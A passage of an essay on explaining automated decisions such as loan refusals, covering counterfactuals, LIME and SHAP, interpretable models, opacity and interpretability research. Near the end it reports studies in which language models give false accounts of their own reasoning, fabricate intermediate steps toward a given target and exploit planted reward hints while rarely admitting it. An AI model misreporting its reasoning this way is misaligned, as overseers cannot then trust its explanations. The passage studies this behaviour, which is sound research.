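where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on input k. Suppose it is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for card debt, and that the applicant would have qualified with either £4,000 more income or £3,000 less debt. The income change has a distance of 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5 and the debt change 3,000 / 2,000 = 1.5, so the program reports the income change. Many applicants would find it easier to pay off the debt. Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual is not always the most useful one, and suggest giving people several.

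They tested the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Using a plain squared distance, the program calculated that one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4 to get an average prediction. Once they allowed for how widely each input varies, the answer became a plausible 2.9 along with a much better exam score. The counterfactuals for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network was biased. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

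Counterfactuals do distinguish the two lenders. The lenient lender would tell the applicant that either having no missed payments or having less debt would have been enough to get the loan. The strict lender would tell the applicant that they needed both.

### Methods that disagree

People who use these tools tend to run several on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

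To measure how common this is, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The datasets covered defendants scored by COMPAS, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The researchers checked, among other things, whether each pair of methods gave the same most important inputs, in the same order and with the same sign.

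The COMPAS data had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders for a neural network trained on that data. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

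Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because they measure different things. Fixing only one of the applicant's two problems would not change the strict lender's decision, so a method that tests inputs one at a time would score both problems at zero. SHAP scores them at one half each. A lender can exploit such disagreements by running six methods and showing the applicant whichever result it likes best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make conflicts rarer, but the methods could still agree on scores that mislead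 the applicant, as they might about the two lenders.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A dishonest lender can go further than choosing between explanation methods and disguise a discriminatory model so that the explanations point to something harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) with models that decided entirely by race or, for German loan applicants, entirely by gender.

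The disguise led LIME to list a harmless input instead of race as the most important one in every test case on two crime datasets, and instead of gender in 91% of the loan cases. The disguise worked somewhat less often on SHAP. The simplest version succeeded in 84% of the COMPAS cases and 85% of the loan cases, and a version with two decoy inputs succeeded in only 67% of the COMPAS cases. The disguises aimed at SHAP also changed some decisions, so the disguised models matched the original discriminatory ones 75% to 91% of the time.

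Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. But comparing decisions across groups still reveals the hidden bias, because a model that decides by gender approves nearly all applicants of one gender and refuses nearly all of the other, whatever its explanations show. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. LIME or SHAP explanations that show no bias are therefore weak evidence that a lender does not discriminate.

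### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that SHAP can be unreliable even when the lender is honest. They consider someone who wants to know how the model's output would change if one input changed, and who has only the input's score to go on. Their main theorem applies under four conditions:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output over the baseline.
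- The scores are linear. If the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, then each input's score depends only on its own contribution.
- The input can take a continuous range of values around the person's own value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the person and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

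SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, both meet the two conditions on scores. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the condition on models.

The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose the estimated risk depends only on debt, the applicant's risk is 0.3, and the average risk over the baseline is 0.2. A complete method must give debt a score of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Two networks could both match these figures even if, near the applicant's level of debt, risk rises with debt in one and falls in the other. Debt would score 0.1 in both, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether paying off some debt would help.

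The theorem limits how reliably any rule can tell, from the score alone, whether risk rises or falls with debt. If p is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when risk rises, and q is its worst-case chance when risk falls, then p + q ≤ 1. A coin toss reaches this limit, since it is right half the time in either case.

This result covers the worst case, so the scores might still do well on the networks that people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They changed inputs, recorded how the networks responded, and compared the results with inferences drawn from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not reliably, and no method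 did much better than guessing on images.

The theorem has important exceptions. For a linear model such as the scorecard, the common methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Anyone who can run the model can also test it directly instead of relying on the scores. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. A laptop could run the loan network that many times in seconds.

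A revision of *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) that responds to these theorems shows that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. A lender might therefore do better to score an applicant's repayment history as a whole than to score each late payment separately.

### What partial explanations are good for

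Even an unreliable explanation can help a developer find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would have been of little use on text from other sources. Occasional errors by LIME would matter little here, because a developer can check each explanation against the data.

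A refused applicant usually cannot check the explanation they are given. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations to Society* that most current methods serve experts who are debugging a system, whereas the public wants to know why a decision was made and how it could have come out differently. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better one next time.

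Counterfactuals are most convincing as a way to help people get a better decision next time. A correct counterfactual is true of the network, and anyone with access can confirm it by running the altered file. It has limits as advice, because the lender may retrain the network before the applicant returns, and because changing one thing often changes others. For example, someone who takes a new job to earn more will have a shorter employment record. Counterfactuals also help people contest factual errors by showing which facts mattered, but they do much less to help anyone understand or challenge the rule itself. An applicant who learns that £15,000 more income would have been enough still does not know why the lender requires it, or whether it requires the same of everyone.

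### Rudin's case for interpretable models

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain complex ones. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and nobody knows which, so one that agrees with the model 90% of the time will mislead one person in ten.

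This objection is strong against a single simplified account of the whole network, but weaker against a counterfactual, which describes one applicant's file and doesn't try to replace the model. Rudin also points out that an explanation can match a model's outputs while citing the wrong inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

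Rudin's main example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The whole model is:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of past cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

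The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, with similar rates of each type of error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and clerks make mistakes when they enter them. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With the short list, a defendant could check every fact in a minute. Unlike Eric Loomis, they could see exactly how the model uses gender, and object to it. A judge could see that the list ignores how serious the current offence is, and allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, and many judges may not know this.

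However, this comparison provides little evidence about natural opacity because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. The example shows that a court can avoid a trade secret without losing accuracy, but not that a short list of rules can match a deep network.

In Rudin's broader experience, when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, such as age or number of arrests, complex models often do no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and corrected false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more skill and effort to build, and that companies make money from secrecy,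 but says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

Rudin suggests two legal rules. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter ban, under which an organisation must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard to prove, since somebody could find a better interpretable model the following year. The reporting rule seems more practical, and it would at least make lenders test a simple scorecard before buying a neural network.

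### What counts as interpretable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand how its training behaves, for example whether it will always settle on the same answer.

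The three-line scorecard is simulatable, but the loan network is not, because it would take a clerk fourteen hours to work through. Simulatability depends on more than the type of model, however. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a decision tree with hundreds of branches may be harder to follow than a very small neural network. A lender could therefore obey a rule that required "a linear model" and still produce something no applicant could use.

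Even a short formula can mislead people who read its weights as causes. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu. Its weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age and weak immunity, which make people more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. An applicant can see that a scorecard awards eight points for living at one address for years, but should not conclude that staying there makes people repay their debts. An interpretable model shows how the lender reached its decision, but not whether the lender is right about borrowers.

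### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends mainly on the type of data. Loan files, like most records about defendants and benefit claimants, are tabular data, with one row per person and one column per fact. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap could still mean many wrongful refusals at a large bank.

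Newer interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets. These models work like scorecards, except that each input contributes through a curve instead of a fixed number of points. They do worse when the result depends on complicated combinations of inputs. The paper also notes that deep networks are generally not the most accurate choice for tables. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, usually beat them but are also hard to interpret. A lender deciding whether to give up its scorecard should therefore compare it with boosted trees as well as a neural network.

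*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. It was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on one dataset and matched them on two others. On a fourth, it was less accurate than one of the best recent neural models for tabular data. This suggests that the loss of accuracy on tabular data is often small, though such a network is interpretable in a looser sense than a scorecard that an applicant can add up by hand.

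It is still hard to know in advance which interpretable model to choose. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen of them on 216 tabular datasets. For predicting a quantity, the same few methods tended to perform best, and the dataset's characteristics helped predict the ranking. Billa and colleagues found no such regular pattern for sorting cases into categories, such as repayment and default. Methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. A lender would have to try several methods on its own data, but this is a modest expense for a bank.

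The loss of accuracy is much larger for images, and deep networks generally do best when data are plentiful. Rudin agrees that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can make such networks interpretable in some ways without making them less accurate. A network might classify a picture by comparing parts of it with examples it has learned, though a person still could not follow the calculation from the pixels to the answer. Post-hoc methods are also weakest for images. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps of the areas a network relied on were almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A hospital that wanted a fully interpretable model for reading X-rays would probably have to accept more missed diagnoses, whereas a lender that went back to a scorecard might lose very little accuracy.

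## Whether some machine decisions are beyond human understanding

Where no interpretable model is accurate enough, any explanation has to come from the complex one. Chesterman, however, describes some deep learning methods as impossible to explain in terms that humans can comprehend. "Impossible" could mean any of three things:

- Not yet: nobody has explained the decision so far.
- Not in time: nobody could explain it with the people, money and time available before someone needs the explanation.
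- Never: no human could explain it, however long they had and whatever tools they used.

The claim that people cannot yet understand a machine decision depends on the current state of research and could be out of date next year. Whether they can understand it in time depends on the setting, since a court with one defendant and six months can spend longer on a decision than a lender with a thousand applications a day. Looking for better methods of explanation would be pointless only if people could never understand the decision.

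People often argue that humans will never understand some machine decisions, using evidence that shows only that humans don't understand them yet. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares work on language models to gardening, because a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. But botanists have learned a great deal about how tomato plants work.

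### Knowing every step

Many philosophers start from two definitions that Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives for computer simulations:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if, given the person's nature, they could not possibly know all of those elements.

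"Epistemically relevant" roughly means whatever bears on whether to believe the result, and what that includes varies with the process. The definition of essential opacity sounds like the "never" claim, but Humphreys applies it to simulations because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice, which is closer to "not in time".

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, revise both definitions. They require a person to have access to all the steps of the justification and be able to survey them, rather than to know the relevant elements. A person may lack access because the computer discards its intermediate results faster than anyone can record them, or may be unable to survey the steps because there are too many to check in a finite time. For essential opacity, Durán and Formanek base this limit on human time and mental capacity.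 They do not use logical possibility as the standard, because the idea of a person checking a quadrillion steps involves no contradiction.

They also let people skip what they already understand. A programmer who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works may treat its whole operation as one step.

The loan network from the earlier sections is an awkward case for this definition. The clerk with the printout can check every multiplication in fourteen hours, so the calculation is not essentially opaque to the clerk, but the clerk still has no reason to give the applicant. Perhaps the justification should also cover how the weights got their values. Suppose the lender trained the network on 150,000 past borrowers, went through the files 20 times, and needed three times as many multiplications per file as a decision takes. The clerk would then have about 450 billion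 multiplications to check, which would take roughly 14,000 years and show only that the training program had calculated correctly.

Surveying the steps of a calculation shows that it is right. Durán and Formanek have good reason to ask about this, because they want to know when scientists may believe a simulation, but a refused applicant is asking a different question.

### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

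Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who does not know why a system made its decision and whether they could find out. Opacity is shallow when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could discover why. It is standard when even experts cannot explain the output after research. It is deep when nobody could know the reason, even with perfect expertise.

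Müller's argument for deep opacity is about what a set of data might reveal, so it addresses a different question from the "never" claim, which it resembles. Suppose the lender wants to promise past borrowers that its training files are anonymous. Somebody may later combine the files with pharmacy records, or invent a new method of analysis, and find out which borrowers were ill. No expert can list every such discovery in advance, so nobody can justify the promise, and borrowers cannot give properly informed consent.

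This is a good argument about privacy because the future is open-ended. But once a loan has been refused, the applicant's file, the weights and the output are all fixed, and no later dataset can change how the file and weights produced that output. Deep opacity in Müller's sense therefore does not support the claim that a refusal is beyond explanation. Standard opacity does apply to the loan network, but Müller's evidence for it is mostly that programmers do not know how their networks work, which again shows only that they do not know yet.

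### The argument from size

The simplest argument for the "never" claim is that large networks are too large:

- A person understands a decision only if they can survey every step that produced it.
- A large network takes more steps than anyone could survey in a lifetime.
- So nobody can understand a large network's decisions.

The premise about the number of steps is true of the biggest models. If a language model with a trillion weights uses each weight once to produce a word fragment, the clerk would need about 32,000 years to check one fragment.

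The premise about surveying is flawed. The clerk can survey the loan network without understanding its decision, so surveying is not enough for understanding. It isn't necessary either, because an explanation can leave out most of the steps, as the one about the melting snow did. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence. Humphreys uses the example to show that people need higher-level descriptions to make sense of such a calculation.

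A better version of the argument is that understanding a network requires only an accurate summary short enough to follow, and that some networks have no such summary. A counting exercise shows that this is at least possible. If a lender records 50 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2⁵⁰ possible files, or about a quadrillion. Any rule must either approve or refuse each file, so there are about 2 to the power of a quadrillion possible rules. But there are only 100³⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 3,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, or about 2 to the power of 20,000. Almost every possible rule therefore has no exact one-page description.

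However, training favours rules that fit regularities in how people repay loans, rather than picking rules at random, and regularities make a short description possible. When one applicant asks about one refusal, the summary also need not be exact or cover the other quadrillion files. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether a useful summary of it exists.

### The argument from alien concepts

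A different argument for the "never" claim concerns what the network has learned:

- To understand a decision, a person needs a concept for each factor that made an important difference to it.
- Training can produce factors for which people have no concepts.
- People cannot learn some of those concepts.
- So nobody can understand the decisions that depend on them.

Explanations clearly need concepts. A method such as SHAP, which scores inputs that already have names, would miss a factor that has no name, and networks probably learn some factors of this kind. Humphreys raises the general possibility in a footnote about non-human conceptual categories, but leaves open how far humans could understand them.

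The argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot learn the concepts. The fact that nobody has a concept today is weak evidence that people cannot learn it, since nobody had the concept of a virus until fairly recently. Board games are a good test of the claim, because programs play them better than any human and anyone can check who won.

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Chesterman's example of natural opacity is a move from the first game, but the famous move is the program's 37th in the second game, which surprised Lee and the commentators. Lee told Google DeepMind that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that the move changed his mind and "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

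Even at the time, people could explain part of how AlphaGo chose a move. It had a policy network that proposed moves, a value network that predicted the winner from a given position, and a search that used both to look ahead. AlphaGo played the 37th move because its search found that the move led to promising positions. That explanation is true but nearly useless to a Go player, because it leaves out what was good about the positions.

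Professional Go players nevertheless seem to have learned from such programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of the moves stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, when players also started trying new moves earlier in their games. The timing doesn't prove that the programs caused these changes. Even if they did, a professional could have improved by memorising the openings a program plays most often, without understanding why they work.

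### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of the claim about learning. The researchers worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to extract concepts that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

For this purpose a concept is a direction in the numbers that one layer of the network produces. Write z for the list of numbers that the layer produces for a given position, and v for a list of weights that turns z into a single score, v · z. The researchers found and filtered the concepts in four steps:

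1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to depend on something that the program had learned late in its training.
2. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, such that v · z was at least as high along the preferred line as along the worse ones (or at least as low, if the plan was to avoid something). Keeping the total small forces most of the weights to zero.
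3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, using example positions, and then tested it on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They checked whether they could rebuild each remaining v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, using 17,184 positions from each. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

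Four grandmasters then took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
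|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. These are small numbers, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised on unrelated puzzles. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues did make such a comparison for the student program, which improved much more when taught with examples of the concept than with random positions.

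The grandmasters' written comments are perhaps better evidence than their scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's move but, after seeing the calculations, explained in ordinary chess vocabulary that the advanced pawn ruled out one of Black's plans and gave White a target to attack.

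The teaching did not work for one concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles chose a different move in a later one. The researchers suggest that this concept might need more examples.

The study is good evidence that people can sometimes learn what such a program has discovered, but much weaker evidence that they always can. The researchers searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer, and kept only those that another program could learn from examples, so a concept that no human could grasp would probably have dropped out before any grandmaster saw it. The remaining concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. The students were also among the strongest players in the world, and an ordinary player might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

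### Tracing a computation inside a language model

With AlphaZero, the researchers looked for general concepts. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to trace the intermediate steps of a single output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a method that they call attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active units is hard to interpret. The method gets round this as follows:

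1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates most of the original's internal calculations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. They label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.
3. They run a prompt and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size shows how much the replacement has missed.
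4. They draw a graph in which each point is an active feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature affects another. They delete the weak points and arrows, and group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The model was asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

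One of the medical examples is closer to a decision about a person, and a doctor could follow the graph's explanation of it and disagree. The model had to name the one other symptom worth checking in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Its answer was visual disturbances. According to the graph, the pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that was not mentioned in the prompt, and these features led to the answer. Suppressing them changed the answer to decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder problem.

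In another case, where a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared one diagnosis with another.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs simplify heavily and don't explain how the model moves information between words. Their most consistent finding was that the model's mechanisms are complex, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully. This is some evidence for the improved argument from size, at least for complete explanations.

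The method is also slow. When it works, a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and each graph covers the choice of only one word or word fragment. Suppose a lender used a language model to refuse 1,000 applicants a day, and one graph was enough to explain each refusal. At an hour and a half per graph, the lender would need nearly 190 trained analysts working eight-hour days. At the success rate in Anthropic's tests, about 750 of the applicants would still get no useful explanation.

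These figures date from March 2025 and concern a model that was then five months old. Companies now use newer and more capable models, and Lindsey and colleagues expected to replace their method with significantly different ones. The share of prompts that researchers can explain today could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

### When a model gives the wrong account of itself

Asking the model why it gave an answer would be much quicker, but its explanation may be false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

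When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right result, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that nobody wrote down. People also misdescribe how they reach answers, but that does not help someone who has to rely on the description.

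In another test, the prompt gave the model a target answer to a calculation and asked it to show its working. The graph showed the model working backwards from the target and making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. This is similar to a loan officer deciding to refuse an applicant and then adjusting the affordability figures to fit.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested, without looking inside the models, how often the reasoning that models write before answering mentions something that influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7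 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model in six settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Without planted hints, the problem looks less common. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and, separately, whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Such systematic contradictions appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

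Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did badly on one test and very well on the other. The tests detect different faults. A model that always favoured applicants from one town, but always gave some other reason, would never contradict itself, so only a test like Chen and colleagues' would catch it. A lender could run that test by adding an irrelevant detail to an applicant's file and, if the decision changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

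These results show that a model's own account is poor evidence of what drove its answer, but not that the answer is beyond human understanding. In each experiment, the researchers identified what had influenced the answer by changing the prompt or tracing the calculation.

### Explaining a model and explaining one refusal

A regulator who wants to know how a network will treat new kinds of applicant needs an account of its mechanism, and so does an engineer who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour. Such accounts are still far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a problem in a model, so finding none would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

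A refused applicant wants to know only which facts in the file were enough for the refusal. For a network like the lender's, that question always has a true answer, because the same file always gets the same result and so all 50 facts together guarantee the refusal. One can then drop any fact that could take any other value without changing the decision, and continue until none of the remaining facts can go. The remaining facts might be two missed payments and a high level of debt, or a list of 40 items that is accurate but not much use.

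Finding the list can take a lot of computation, because the refusal has to hold for every possible combination of the dropped facts' values. Ten dropped facts with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and each further fact multiplies that number by ten. So even here the real limit may be time. The method also depends on inputs that mean something to the applicant, such as income and missed payments. A list of pixels from an X-ray would not help a patient, so the argument from alien concepts is stronger there.

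The evidence suggests that people do not yet understand the mechanisms of large models, and that organisations using such models to make thousands of decisions a day cannot understand each decision in time. Nobody has produced a decision and shown that no human could ever understand it. The board games that once seemed to offer examples are now some evidence against the idea that such decisions exist.

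However, Chesterman's choice between finding new forms of explanation, accepting unexplained decisions and not letting machines decide does not depend on the claim that humans can never understand some machine decisions. A lender faces the same choice if it cannot explain a decision accurately by the date it must answer the applicant, even if a researcher could have worked out the reasons a year later.

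## Accepting unexplained decisions on the strength of testing

A lender that cannot explain a refusal in time may still be able to show that its network predicts defaults well. One of Chesterman's three responses to natural opacity is to accept the refusal on that basis. The paper calls this output-based legitimacy, meaning that people accept a way of making decisions because it gets good results, even if no one understands how it works. The main argument for it comes from medicine.

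### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why. Regulators now approve drugs on the strength of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment and record what happens to each group. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in results is good evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody knows how the drug works.

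Treatments backed by convincing explanations have sometimes harmed people. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped the trial early because these people were getting more lung cancer than the comparison group.

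Applied to machine decisions, the argument runs:

- It is reasonable to use a treatment that nobody can explain if good tests show that it does better than the alternatives.
- People can also test a prediction system that nobody can explain.
- So it is reasonable to use such a system if good tests show that it does better than the alternatives.

Bjerring and Busch go further in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, concluding that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have an obligation, unless something outweighs it, to align their verdicts with those of the systems, even though many of the systems will be black boxes. Suppose an opaque network misses 5 of every 100 cancers and the best interpretable model misses 10. A hospital that insists on the interpretable model so that it can explain its decisions will miss five more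 cancers in every hundred.

Automated loan and sentencing decisions resemble the use of drugs only partly. A patient hears the risks and can decline the drug, but nobody asks a defendant to consent to a risk score. An approved drug stays the same molecule, whereas a lender may retrain its network every month. Drug trials also test a treatment in use, while most tests of prediction systems only compare predictions with past records. Those tests don't show what will happen once people act on the predictions.

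### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek hold that although nobody can survey every step of a large computer simulation, a researcher is justified in believing its result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine may taste the same as a lucky cup from a bad one, but only the owner of the reliable machine has reason to expect another good cup tomorrow.

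Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence, and a lender could use all of them:

- Verification and validation: the lender checks that the network does the intended arithmetic, then compares its predictions with how the loans turned out.
- Robustness analysis: the lender builds models of quite different kinds, such as a network, a set of boosted trees and a scorecard, and sees whether they agree. An applicant whom only the network refuses deserves a second look.
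- A history of successes and failures with the method.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself because one expert's view may be idiosyncratic.

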